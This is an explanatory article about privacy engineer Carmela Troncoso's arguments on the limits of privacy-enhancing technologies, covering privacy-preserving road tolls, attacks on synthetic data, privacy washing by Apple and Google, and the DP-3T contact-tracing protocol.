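# Carmela Troncoso on the limits and politics of privacy technology

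## Who is Carmela Troncoso, and what does she argue about technology and privacy?

Carmela Troncoso is a Spanish telecommunications engineer who designs systems that limit what companies, governments and strangers can learn from people's data. She also publicly criticizes the claims made for such systems. She argues that privacy technology cannot make a harmful system harmless, that companies use it to make bad data practices look acceptable, and that the few firms in control of phones and cloud services decide what everyone else may build. Outside her field, people mostly know her for leading the team behind DP-3T, a contact-tracing protocol from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

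According to a profile in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, Troncoso earned her doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium in 2011, worked at a telecommunications research center in Galicia, and became an assistant professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2017. At EPFL she ran SPRING, the Security and Privacy Engineering Laboratory. On 1 March 2025, according to her Max Planck Society page, she became a scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, which is in the German city of Bochum.

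Troncoso builds privacy tools and tries to break them. Her team has written cryptographic software that lets investigative journalists share documents, and has helped the Red Cross use biometrics without a large central database. It has also tested other people's products. *Towards a privacy-preserving digital society*, a University of Geneva research summary, reports that the team found encrypted DNS, which is supposed to hide the websites a device looks up, falls far short of protecting users. The team also found that artificial records generated from real ones still carry privacy risks when people use them for machine learning.

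Troncoso developed much of the argument with Seda Gürses, a researcher at TU Delft in the Netherlands who studies how companies produce software and how that affects privacy. The two have written together since at least 2011. Gürses also helped organize the International Workshop on Privacy Engineering, which began in 2015 as a place to propose concrete tools and methods for engineers, according to *Moving Privacy Engineering into Practice* (Del Álamo and Gürses, 2016).

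### A toll road that does not track drivers

A privacy-enhancing technology (PET) is a technical method that limits what others can learn from data or do with it. The messaging app Signal is a familiar example. It encrypts messages so that the company running the service cannot read them. Troncoso (2017) worked through a less obvious example, electronic road tolls, in her lecture slides *privacy-preserving systems*.

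Suppose a government wants to charge drivers according to where and how much they drive. The obvious design puts a satellite receiver in each car and sends its position to the toll authority, which calculates the bill. The authority then holds a record of every driver's movements, which drivers must trust it with. Troncoso instead started by separating the components the driver controls from those the driver doesn't, then asked what each piece of data was for. The system needs location to calculate the bill, the amount to charge the driver, personal details to send the bill, and payment data to collect the money. The authority needs to know the amount but not the route, so the box in the car can calculate the total and send that.

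But a driver could tamper with the box and report a smaller total. Troncoso's answer uses *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. Once the box has committed to its location and price figures, it cannot change them, and the authority cannot read them. The commitments are *homomorphic*, so the authority can add up the sealed prices without opening them. If C(p) is the commitment to a price p, then C(p₁) · C(p₂) = C(p₁ + p₂), leaving out the random numbers that keep the prices hidden. The authority can therefore check the reported total against the sealed prices. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing the facts behind it, then shows that each price follows the official tariff.

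All of this depends on someone having settled the purpose beforehand. Purpose limitation is the rule that an organization may use data or a system only for the purpose it was made for, and law, design or both can enforce it. Here the design does much of the enforcing, since the authority cannot give the police a map of journeys that it never received. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the companion principle, data minimization, as collecting only the data strictly necessary for a given task. It is part of both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law. In practice, however, data-driven systems use much more data than they technically need, as Biega and Finck showed in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*.

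### What data minimization asks of an engineer

The toll system was one of two case studies in "Engineering Privacy by Design", a 2011 paper by Gürses, Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, a privacy engineer at KU Leuven. "Privacy by design" is the idea that developers should build privacy in from the start, and Ontario's privacy commissioner had promoted it as a set of seven principles. Diaz gave a talk with the same title as the paper that November. In her abstract, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), she complained that the principles were vague and that engineers could not learn from them what to build. She proposed data minimization as the necessary first step.

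The other case study was an electronic petition. The provider must see the votes but does not need to know who cast them, so the design hides identity. In the toll system, the authority must know who the driver is to send a bill, so the design hides location. Minimizing data therefore does not have to mean making people anonymous. For each system, the engineer has to work out which facts are unnecessary for its purpose. According to Diaz, that takes specific expertise, an analysis of the context, and a balance between the security and privacy interests of several parties. For example, the driver wants secrecy and the authority wants to be paid. Because each system needs this analysis, Diaz warned against "check lists" that an organization can tick off for compliance while leaving some of the risks in place.

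Troncoso still supports privacy by design, and her 2017 slides conclude that it "rocks!" but that realizing it is "non-trivial". She objects to what she calls the usual approach, in which an organization starts out wanting all the data, finds out how much of it data protection law allows, and collects that. Both approaches might be legal, but in hers the organization starts from the purpose and collects only the data needed to achieve it and to maintain the service's integrity.

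By then Troncoso was also criticizing one of the paper's own terms, data minimization. She called it a "bad metaphor" because the amount of data in the system as a whole does not shrink. The toll box still stores every journey. Other designs put the data on a server under a key that only the user has, or split them among several servers so that no single one can read them. These designs reduce the risk and the amount of trust that a user has to place in others. By 2015 the three researchers had broken the idea down into six strategies, which Gürses's 2019 slides for a Radboud University summer school list as minimizing collection, disclosure, centralization, linkability, replication and retention.

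The 2011 paper had some influence on policy. ENISA, the EU's network security agency, drew on it for the "minimise" strategy in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014), and Article 25 of the GDPR later made data protection by design a legal duty. Article 25 seems to be vague too. *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a legal analysis of the article, finds it unclear about methods, poor at addressing the people who engineer systems, and short on incentives. This supports Diaz's complaint about the principles, but showing that companies treat them as a box-ticking exercise would require evidence from inside the companies.

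Troncoso later returned to the billing problem with Kostova and Gürses. *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso, 2020) points out that the textbook version assumes a single provider that writes and runs everything itself. A real provider is likely to rent storage from one company and computation from another, and both will change their software on their own schedules. Sending requests to these services can reveal how many clients the provider has. The provider could hide the number by adding dummy requests, but if the rented service then moves to a cheaper and slower plan, the provider must either send fewer dummies or serve its customers more slowly. Kostova and colleagues concluded that privacy researchers systematically treat engineering as a black box. Troncoso's own toll design, with its one toll authority, seems open to the same criticism. This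 problem leads to her broader argument, because an engineer cannot guarantee the behavior of software that somebody else controls.

### Three claims that can stand or fall separately

It helps to take Troncoso's public position apart, since the evidence for one part of it may do nothing for another.

Troncoso argues that technology alone does not remove a social harm. In EPFL's *Perfect privacy technology and chasing rainbows*, she asks of any privacy-enhancing technology, "did the technology prevent harm from the system", or is the system as harmful as before? The opposite belief, that technology alone can solve a social or political problem, is called techno-solutionism. The critic Evgeny Morozov wrote a book against it, and in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview with him, Schüll quotes his description of an ideology that recasts politics or public health as "neatly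 defined problems" with computable solutions. Troncoso does not use the word in her interviews with Horizons and EPFL or in the 2017 slides, so it is safer to treat it as other people's label for the view she opposes.

For example, if the toll prices poorer commuters off the road, collecting it with zero-knowledge proofs won't change that. One could test her claim by finding systems in which a PET works exactly as specified and measuring what happens to the people affected. A case in which the PET alone ended the harm would count against her claim, and her own work comes close to providing one. The Taliban seized biometric databases when they returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, and the Red Cross design that Troncoso described to Horizons avoids creating such a database. Her claim therefore looks strong for harms that follow from a system's purpose, but much weaker for harms that occur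 when data reaches people who would misuse it.

Troncoso uses the term "privacy washing" for the use of privacy claims or privacy technology to make a harmful data practice look responsible. She told Horizons that there is "a lot of" it, and in the EPFL interview she accused Google and Apple of it by name. One well-documented case would establish that PETs *can* lend legitimacy to a harmful practice. Showing that they often do is harder, because it requires evidence that regulators or customers accepted something they would otherwise have refused. That evidence could come from internal documents, or from experiments in which people judge the same practice with and without a privacy label. Troncoso's remark in the Max Planck Society's *Sicherheit und Privatsphäre im digitalen Raum schützen* (2026) that digital hygiene is not big technology companies' business model gives a motive but not proof.

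Troncoso also argues that Google and Apple limit who can build technology. She says they "close the market" through infrastructure power, which is the power a company has over others because their software must run on its phones, operating systems or clouds. This is probably the easiest of her claims to check. An operating system's rules are largely visible to developers, so one can look for a government or developer that wanted to build something lawful but found that the platform did not allow it, and see whether it gave way. Contact tracing in 2020 provided such a test. Dependence alone would not prove her claim, because a company that can easily change suppliers has little to fear from any one of them. A law that forces a platform open would also limit the claim.

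### Privacy as a means

Troncoso's arguments rest on the premise that privacy "is a means with which to protect ourselves", as she told EPFL. "It's not about protecting privacy for privacy's sake, but because it protects us", she told Horizons. Her example was the dispute over abortion in the United States, where location records or data from menstrual tracking apps could be used against women.

Troncoso values privacy because it shields people from harm. An engineer who values privacy for itself can stop once the data no longer leak, but on her view the engineer still has to ask what the system does to people. By specifying the kind of privacy she means, Troncoso also answers a criticism by Pohle (2019). In *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, Pohle compared discussing privacy by design without defining privacy to discussing "democracy by design" without saying which kind of democracy.

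Treating privacy only as a means of preventing harm has drawbacks, though. People disagree about harm at least as much as they disagree about privacy, and someone can propose a better means of preventing it. A government might argue that watching everybody protects them more effectively than leaving them alone. A person who regards privacy as a right, as EU law does, doesn't have to win that argument every time. Troncoso can reply that her idea of harm is broad, since in the EPFL interview she also worried about how unlimited data collection affects democracy. That helps, but it makes harm harder to measure, and her other claims depend on somebody measuring it.

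### Untested software, tested vaccines

Troncoso contrasts vaccines with digital systems, which can hurt people but don't have to be tested before release. She points out that during the pandemic people got access to vaccines only after proper testing, which is how society usually handles new technologies. Software companies release first and repair later, and she sees the same habit in machine learning. She attributes the difference to how visible the harm is. An unsafe vaccine kills people and an unsafe car crashes, whereas with digital technologies "the damage is slower and harder to see".

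The comparison is fair as a complaint about who carries the risk, since in each case millions of people use a product they cannot inspect and bear the consequences if it fails. But the history is more complicated than she suggests. Cars were common on American roads for decades, and caused a great many visible deaths, before federal safety standards became compulsory for new cars in the late 1960s. Cars also did slow damage through leaded fuel, which regulators took even longer to stop.

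Her point about slow damage weakens the vaccine comparison more than she seems to acknowledge. It explains why the public does not demand tests, but it also suggests that a test modeled on a vaccine trial would miss much of what worries her. In a trial, researchers give a fixed product to one group and not to another, then count outcomes they chose beforehand, over months or a few years. A trial of a fingerprint scanner in Kabul in 2015 would have shown that it recognized fingerprints, but the danger depended on who would control the database six years later. Similarly, a menstrual tracking app can be harmless until a legislature changes the law.

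Software also changes too often for a certificate to stay accurate. The development teams that Kostova and colleagues describe may release a new version every two weeks, or every day, so a certificate issued in January might describe a product that no longer exists by March. A closer model might be the safety analysis that engineers do before building a bridge, repeated after each major change. For data systems, this would mean asking at the design stage who could access the data and what they could do with them, which is more or less what Troncoso did with the toll road. Those questions would reveal the risk posed by the database in Kabul, but not harms that nobody thought to ask about, so some monitoring after release seems unavoidable.

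Troncoso wants technology to be released more slowly and with more control, though she doesn't go as far as demanding a trial for every app. She also wants people to accept that some flaws may turn out to be impossible to fix. Waiting has drawbacks too, which the vaccine comparison tends to obscure. Regulators in 2020 were under heavy pressure to move quickly, and so was Troncoso, whose team's contact-tracing protocol went from a design on paper to an app on Swiss phones within a few months.

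## When does privacy technology protect people, and when does it excuse harmful data use?

The toll authority in Troncoso's design needs only one number from each driver, so an engineer can hide everything else. A hospital that shares patient records for research has a harder problem, because it doesn't know what the researchers will look for. Troncoso and Theresa Stadler, then a doctoral researcher in her laboratory, argued in *Why the search for a privacy-preserving data sharing mechanism is failing* (2022) that no technology solves this problem in general.

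### Why detailed records are hard to share safely

Analysts want microdata, datasets with one detailed record per person. Such data contain rare patterns, like a medical anomaly or a fraudulent payment, that tend to disappear in averages. Analysts can also reuse the data for questions nobody had in mind during collection.

Detailed records can identify people even without their names. In an interview with EPFL, Troncoso gave the example of Netflix, which published customer records without names for a competition to improve its recommendations. Researchers then identified people by comparing the movie ratings with ratings on other websites.

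A data holder can blur or delete whatever might identify someone. Under *k-anonymity*, each record must match at least k − 1 others on the identifying attributes, such as age and postcode. But someone has to decide which attributes are identifying, and an attacker who knows four of a record's 20 attributes could know any of 4,845 possible sets. Even if each attribute has only two possible values, 20 attributes allow more than a million different records, so many records in a dataset of a few thousand people could be unique.

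The data holder can guess what attackers know and remove only that, which leaves people exposed if the guess is wrong. Or it can guard against every combination, which often destroys most of the data's usefulness. Stadler and Troncoso concluded that the search for one mechanism with full flexibility, high accuracy and strong privacy "comes close to chasing rainbows".

This is a generalization from many failures rather than a proof. It concerns data with many attributes per person and may well not apply to a table with three columns. Stadler and Troncoso also explained why people keep proposing new mechanisms that fail in the same way. Inventors usually measure how much an attacker can learn from their product's output, without checking whether a simpler method would do as well. They also rarely test attacks on their own product, least of all attacks on the people whose records are most exposed.

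Stadler and Troncoso would make data holders choose between limiting what their data can be used for and accepting weak technical protection. Someone with a narrow, well-defined question can use a PET that answers only that question. For example, hospitals can run an agreed set of genetic analyses on encrypted patient data, and the analysts get the results without seeing any patient's record. DP-3T is also a single-purpose tool. Open-ended research, such as the reanalysis of clinical trials, needs detailed data, so technical protection will be weak. For that research, they would rely on law that binds the data to a purpose and procedures that restrict sharing. Some uses fit neither description, and they argued that the businesses built on those uses may have to shrink.

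The legal half of this remedy depends on enforcement, and a hospital that punishes a researcher for leaking a file still can't get the file back.

### One unusual patient

Synthetic data seemed to offer a safe way to release data. A model learns from real records and generates artificial ones, which the data holder releases instead. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) tested how well this protects people, using hospital discharge records from Texas and Adult, a standard income dataset.

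Their main test was *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the original data. If all the records come from an HIV clinic, for example, membership alone reveals a person's diagnosis. The researchers drew samples of 1,000 patients, added a chosen patient to some of them, and trained a generator on each. The attacker saw only the generator's output.

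Suppose the chosen patient had a hospital bill of $2 million. The average bill in the Texas data is about $43,500, and adding this patient to 1,000 others with that average raises it to about $45,400. Because the data now includes a $2 million bill, the generator may also produce artificial patients with bills far above the usual range. Although none of them is a copy of the real patient, the attacker can compare the averages and histograms of datasets generated with and without the patient, then check which kind the published dataset resembles.

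The researchers targeted five outliers in the Texas data, all patients with unusual charges. They measured the *privacy gain*, or how much worse the attacker does with the synthetic data than with the real data. For two of the five, the gain was below 0.1, so the synthetic data protected them little better than publishing the real data would have.

This happened with two generators, PATE-GAN and PrivBayes, whose designers promised *differential privacy*. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what comes out. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for any set of outputs S,

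Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

where A is the algorithm and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The researchers suspected the software rather than the theory. When they fixed the permitted range of each attribute in advance, instead of letting the program read it from the data, the gain improved considerably but still fell short of the guarantee. They concluded that synthetic data either fail to stop such attacks or lose their usefulness, and that they offer no better trade-off than older anonymization methods.

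### Replies from researchers who work on synthetic data

Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, examined the code and objected to the test because the samples without the chosen patient contained no other outliers. In the example above, the attacker therefore only had to notice that *somebody* had an enormous bill. An enormous bill doesn't identify the chosen patient if other patients with enormous bills might be in the data. When Sarmin and colleagues added other outliers to the comparison samples, the attacker wrongly concluded much more often that the chosen patient was in the data.

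They also found that the original comparison favored k-anonymity, because Stadler and colleagues had capped extreme values at the 95th percentile before anonymizing the data but not before generating synthetic data. Both criticisms seem fair. Sarmin and colleagues' explanation of the broken privacy guarantee is less convincing. They blamed the difference between samples with and without an outlier, but differential privacy by definition covers any two datasets that differ in one record, however unusual that record is.

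Sarmin and colleagues then ran their own comparison, with capped values for every method. They trained a classifier on each released dataset to predict patients' risk of dying, and then tried to infer who had been in the original data. The attacker's advantage is the share of members correctly identified minus the share of non-members wrongly accused, so 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty. These are some of the results for Texas:

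| Method | Classifier accuracy | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| k-anonymity, k = 10 | 65% | 0.78 |
| BayNet, 10 bins | 72% | 0.70 |
| PATE-GAN, ε = 10 | 63% | 0.67 |
| PATE-GAN, ε = 0.1 | 51% | 0.52 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 0.1 | 23% | 0.75 |
| TabDDPM, 500 steps | 63% | 0.50 |

BayNet, a statistical generator without a formal privacy guarantee, beat k-anonymity on both measures. That contradicts the claim that synthetic data offer no better trade-off. On a set of credit card records, the attacks on synthetic data barely worked.

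But the results in the table are not very reassuring for the Texas patients. An advantage of 0.70 could mean that the attacker identifies 85% of members and wrongly labels 15% of non-members as members. A classifier that always predicted the most common outcome would be right about 64% of the time, so the methods with the lowest attacker's advantage produced data that were useless for this task. Capping also turns the $2 million bill into an ordinary high one, which helps the patient but hides the case from anyone studying extreme costs. This is roughly the trade-off Stadler and Troncoso described.

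The PATE-GAN and PrivBayes results are also odd. With ε = 0.1, differential privacy should limit the attacker's advantage to at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.11, but Sarmin and colleagues report 0.52 and 0.75. Either the software does not provide the privacy it guarantees, as Stadler and colleagues suspected, or the new test has a problem too.

Later work makes the choice of test look even more important. TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, did well on privacy in the Texas comparison, but Cheng and Bahmani (2025) found it the more vulnerable of the diffusion-based methods they attacked in *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*. They also warned that a common check, which measures how closely artificial records resemble real ones, does not account for membership attacks.

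Could a generator give outliers extra protection? Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, tried this by reducing the influence of unusual records. In their method, the privacy loss of record i from training the generator is at most

εᵢ ≤ (wᵢC / nσ) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where wᵢ is the record's weight, C caps its contribution, n is the number of records, σ is the amount of added noise, and δ is a small allowed probability of failure. Halving a patient's weight halves this bound. On 6,000 simulated records with 120 planted outliers, the attacker's advantage against the most unusual tenth fell from 0.760 to 0.728 at ε = 4. That is a small improvement, and on two of three real datasets the method did not help consistently. It also makes the generator pay less attention to unusual patients, who may belong to minorities that the data already represent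 badly.

Companies and researchers often skip such tests. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, screened papers from three major machine learning and language conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only a small minority of the ICML papers from 2025 that used synthetic data backed up their privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack. In 2022, Stadler and Troncoso had named the vendors Mostly AI and Hazy as examples of products that reached the market quickly. Zhao and colleagues list Hazy's privacy as unverified and say Mostly AI's certificates cover how securely the company handles data rather than what its synthetic records reveal.

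Zhao and colleagues accept that synthetic data can be a practical way to reduce risk, since fewer people handle the real records. They ask only that anyone who claims the data are private name the attacker, say which risks remain, and give at least one piece of evidence. Stadler and Troncoso's position seems compatible with this. They reject the claim that synthetic data solve the problem in general, which would still allow a hospital to use them to test software.

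### Tools that work and still do harm

A better generator would resolve the criticisms so far, but not Troncoso's other complaint, that a PET can work exactly as specified and still serve a harmful purpose.

In the EPFL interview, Troncoso said that Google and Apple "whitewash their harmful practices". As an example, she said that Apple stops apps from collecting information, collects it itself in a supposedly privacy-preserving way, and "then sells it on". Apple's privacy policy states that it does not sell personal data, and Troncoso gave no evidence for the sale, so this is best treated as her allegation. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that Apple would gain from restricting its competitors even without selling anyone's data, because it sells advertising in its App Store and sets the rules under which other companies may track iPhone users.

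She added that "there is no privacy preserving way". She presumably meant that no technique makes this kind of collection harmless, since the literal claim would rule out her own toll system.

*When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) explains more precisely how a working PET can erode privacy. It uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. A patient expects a doctor, but not an advertiser, to know about an illness. A PET blocks some flows and allows others, so someone has to examine those it allows.

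An anonymous credential lets a person prove to a pornographic website that they are an adult without revealing a name or date of birth, and the site cannot use the proof to track them elsewhere. This protects them far better than uploading a passport. But Balsa and Shvartzshnaider argue that once such proofs are common and easy to provide, other services may start to demand them unnecessarily. Services could also ask for a name and address and require proof of both, which would make it harder to keep a pseudonym. This is a prediction about incentives, and a law limiting who may ask for proof could prevent much of it.

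Balsa and Shvartzshnaider acknowledge that because the theory starts from existing norms, it tends to flag any new flow of information as suspicious, including one that would improve on a bad norm. To address this, they then ask whether the new flow serves the purpose of the setting. This step raises the same disagreements about harm that Troncoso's approach faces.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

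In 2021 Apple proposed checking the photos people stored in iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. Many storage companies already scan unencrypted files on their servers, but Apple wanted to do part of the scanning on the phone. Software called NeuralHash would compute a short fingerprint of each photo, and a cryptographic procedure would compare it with fingerprints from a database held by an American child protection organization.

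Troncoso co-wrote a response to such plans, "Bugs in Our Pockets", with Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider quote its description of scanning on phones as "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". In their own analysis, the authorities learn something about everyone scanned, whether or not there is a match. Police in liberal democracies normally need a judge's warrant to intercept someone's communications, but the scanner checks everyone without one. Whoever controls the database could also add other material, such as political images, and phones would search for that just as efficiently.

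The cryptography does not address this danger. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, argue that Apple's system met its specification but did not account for how states might abuse it. They trace the problem to engineers' threat models, or lists of possible attackers, which often treat governments and platforms as trustworthy. Critics also pointed out that the software could produce false matches and could be fooled. Apple paused the plan and then abandoned it. In 2023, its director of user privacy said that the company could not carry it out without endangering users' security and privacy.

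This case supports Troncoso's claim that a PET does not make a system harmless. It is weaker evidence of privacy washing, because finding images of child abuse is a legitimate aim and nobody has shown that Apple used it to hide another purpose.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google's Privacy Sandbox is a better example of privacy technology excusing harmful data use. Advertisers have long tracked people across the web with third-party cookies, small files that let one company recognize the same browser on many sites. Google proposed to replace them with tools inside its Chrome browser. One of these, Topics, worked out a person's interests from their recent browsing and gave advertisers those interests rather than the browsing history.

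Murphy and Shrishak say it would be reasonable to call this privacy washing, because Google kept predicting and targeting behavior and changed only the method. They add that the plan would have strengthened Google's information advantage over other advertising companies, which is close to what Troncoso means by closing the market. Britain's competition authority investigated the plan. In October 2025 Google retired Topics and many of the other tools after too few advertising companies adopted them.

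If the privacy label was meant to win people over, it did not work very well in either case. Security researchers opposed Apple, and regulators and competitors resisted Google. Both companies presented contested systems as privacy protection, but neither case shows that the label got the public to accept something it would otherwise have refused. Successful privacy washing may be harder to spot because nobody complains about it.

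Murphy and Shrishak's view is also not entirely independent of Troncoso's. Shrishak and Troncoso co-authored a 2025 seminar report on privacy washing with others, and both spoke on a 2024 panel about how large companies use PETs to gain power. But people outside their circle share the concern. The organizers of USENIX's *Panel* (2025), whose speakers included two Google employees, suggested in their announcement that PETs with narrow mathematical goals can make real privacy problems worse and harder to detect.

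### Is partial protection better than none?

A defender of PETs can accept nearly all of this and still want to use them, because companies are going to advertise and hospitals are going to share data. If a harmful practice can't be banned, a tool that removes half of the harm is worth having, and critics who hold out for a ban may leave people with no protection.

The Privacy Sandbox supports this side. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider criticize it but concede that it would have been more private than tracking everyone everywhere. Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and later retired Topics. Chrome users therefore got neither a ban on behavioral advertising nor a milder form of it.

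Whether a privacy-enhancing technology (PET) protects people depends on what would have happened without it. It protects them if the data use was already happening and the PET reduces it, as when a hospital that already sends real records to a software supplier switches to synthetic ones. It doesn't protect them if the data use is acceptable only because of the PET. A hospital that would never have published its records, but publishes synthetic versions because a vendor calls them anonymous, has created a new risk for its most unusual patients.

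Apple's plan could go in either category. Scanning photos on the phone exposes less than having a company read every photo on its servers, but more than leaving people's phones alone. In December 2022, when Apple gave up the plan, it announced that it would let customers encrypt their iCloud photos so that the company could not read them. A more private option was available all along, so the choice between scanning on the phone and scanning on the server was misleading.

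It is also hard to know in advance whether a ban is achievable. The EU failed to pass a law to make message scanning compulsory, and in November 2025 its member governments agreed on a position that would permanently let companies scan voluntarily. Opponents who had accepted compulsory scanning as inevitable and worked only on making it more private would have given up too early.

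## What did contact-tracing apps show about who controls digital infrastructure?

Contact tracers ask infected people whom they have met, then warn those contacts. In March 2020 there were too many Covid-19 cases for tracers to keep up, and nobody can name the strangers who sat near them on a train. Several groups of researchers proposed using phones to do part of the job. Troncoso's team designed DP-3T, a protocol that lets a phone warn its owner about a risky contact without anyone building a record of who met whom.

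The cryptography was easier than deployment. The team soon found that an app using the protocol would not run properly on iPhones without Apple's help.

### How DP-3T works

Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, describe the protocol step by step. Suppose Anna and Ben sit next to each other on a bus and both have the app. Anna's phone holds a random secret seed, SKₜ, for day t. Every day it replaces the seed using

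SKₜ₊₁ = H(SKₜ)

where H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. From each day's seed, the phone generates a list of temporary identifiers:

EphID₁ ‖ … ‖ EphIDₙ = PRG(PRF(SKₜ, "broadcast key"))

PRF and PRG are standard cryptographic functions that turn the seed into a long string of random-looking data. The phone cuts this string into n identifiers. If it uses each one for 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day. The phone broadcasts them over Bluetooth in a random order, and without the seed nobody can tell that two of them came from the same phone.

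Ben's phone stores the identifiers it receives, along with the signal strength and the date. Three days later, Anna tests positive. The health authority gives her a code that lets her upload her seed from the first day she was probably contagious. Anyone can use H to compute later seeds from this one but not earlier ones, so it reveals her identifiers only from that day onward. Her phone then picks a new random seed.

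Ben's phone regularly downloads the seeds of people who have tested positive, regenerates their identifiers, and checks them against those it has stored. If it finds a match, it uses the signal strength to estimate how long the two phones were close together. *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals* (Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, 2022) explains how the Swiss app did this. Minutes with a strong signal counted in full, minutes with a medium signal counted half, and the app warned its user if the total reached 15. Ten minutes with a strong signal and 12 with a medium one add up to 16, so Ben would get a warning.

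### What a central server would know

In a centralized system, the server creates the identifiers and can link each one to a user. When Anna tests positive, her phone uploads the identifiers it has received, including Ben's. The server can then warn Ben, but whoever runs it can also find out when he met Anna and for how long, even if he never catches the virus. Singapore pioneered this design, and its police later gained access to the app's data.

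If the police seized a DP-3T server, they would find seeds that infected users had already published and no list of contacts. This is purpose limitation by design, as in Troncoso's toll system. The health authority cannot reuse a record of people's meetings because it never receives one. In her talk *Privacy by Design from Theory to Practice in the Context of COVID-19* (2021), Troncoso also said that the system "sunsets-by-design", presumably meaning that it stops being useful once people stop uploading their seeds.

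The protection has gaps. A hotel could record the identifier of each guest's phone at reception and later learn that a guest was infected if the identifier matched a published seed. Someone watching the network could also infer a positive test from a phone's upload. SwissCovid therefore sent fake uploads at random, about one every five days.

Cryptography also cannot stop an employer from demanding to see a worker's phone. In *Data Justice and COVID 19*, Edwards (2020) describes a bill she and other lawyers drafted to ban such coercion in the UK. The British government insisted that existing law was enough, while Italy, Belgium and Australia passed specific protections. Purpose limitation for contact tracing therefore needed law as well as design, as one would expect from Troncoso's own position.

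### Why the apps needed Apple and Google

A contact-tracing app has to send and receive Bluetooth signals all day while the phone is in someone's pocket. Apple normally restricts Bluetooth for apps that are not on the screen, partly to prevent companies from secretly tracking people. iPhone owners who used apps based on Singapore's had to keep the app open and the phone unlocked. The UK's first app, which was centralized, could detect only 4% of Apple phones, according to Edwards, and the government abandoned it in June 2020. The apps also had to work between iPhones and Android phones without draining the battery, which again required cooperation from Apple and Google.

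On 10 April 2020, Apple and Google announced the system that became Google and Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN). It was largely based on an early version of DP-3T, according to *The SwissCovid App*, a page from EPFL's Center for Digital Trust. The companies ran the protocol themselves, in software they controlled on each phone, and gave health apps a limited set of results instead of simply letting them use Bluetooth in the background.

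Apple and Google also left out a function that would have let an app read the identifiers its phone had received. Centralized apps need that list, so governments could not build them on GAEN. Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London who helped design DP-3T, wrote in the same collection as Edwards that France regarded this as an attack on its sovereignty. Veale called every government Covid-19 app a de facto partnership with Apple and Google. By 2022, more than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas used GAEN, and people had downloaded them at least 90 million times.

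Some countries managed without Apple and Google's system. India used ordinary Bluetooth because few people there have iPhones. *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* (Masel, Petrie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Singapore kept its own protocol and used nearby Android phones to help iPhones detect each other. So the companies could not stop a government from tracing contacts by phone, but they could make it very inconvenient in countries with many iPhones.

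### What the two companies decided

In a slide from January 2021, Troncoso summed up how the system was designed in practice as "Google and Apple decide". Several of the companies' decisions made the apps worse, at least for a while.

The first version of GAEN gave apps only a rough summary of each user's exposure. SwissCovid and the Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian apps needed the total exposure for each day, so their developers had to combine the results of several queries. This delayed warnings by up to eight hours, a problem Google and Apple fixed in version 1.6.

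GAEN also did not release a day's key until it had expired. An infected person who uploaded their keys on Tuesday could still infect people that afternoon, so the phone had to upload Tuesday's key on Wednesday. Most apps needed a second authorization for this, and their fake uploads had to imitate both steps. Troncoso called the restriction "not needed". The companies wanted to stop attackers from rebroadcasting identifiers made from a freshly published key. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux found that this attack worked in Italy and Austria but not in Switzerland, where the system filtered out such keys. App developers could therefore probably have dealt with the attack themselves.

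Owners of older iPhones, such as the iPhone 6, had to wait six months for a compatible version, and many lost interest. The companies later required users to approve uploads. In a June 2021 talk, *Designing technology in pandemic times*, Troncoso said that her team had to redesign the fake uploads, the authentication, the timing and the size of the messages as a result.

Masel and colleagues report that Apple rejected CoEpi, an American app that used people's symptoms, even after its developers got support from a county health department. They say Apple also rejected a proposal to let infected users who had received a warning choose to share more data with contact tracers. Some of Masel's colleagues worked on CoEpi and India's app, so they are not neutral, but their account is specific enough for Apple to dispute.

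Troncoso blames the companies for only some of the problems. She and her colleagues say the main difficulties worldwide were procedural and social. Many health systems had no digital way to send patients a code, so staff phoned or texted them, often late. Estonia connected its app to electronic health records, but some patients could not log in to confirm their infection. The privacy work also went well beyond cryptography. Firewalls and other standard server software recorded more about users than the team expected, so the team redesigned its logging several times.

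### Did the apps work?

Masel and colleagues explain why it was difficult for the apps to succeed. An app prevents an infection only if the infected person and their contact both have it, it detects their meeting, the infected person gets a test quickly, the warning goes out, and the contact changes their behavior. If each of these six steps independently works 80% of the time, the apps reduce transmission by 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If each works 40% of the time, the reduction is only 0.4%.

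*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* gives the most favorable estimate from a large country. It calculates that the app prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year, with a plausible range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. The result depends on how much people reduced their contacts after a warning, which the researchers had to estimate.

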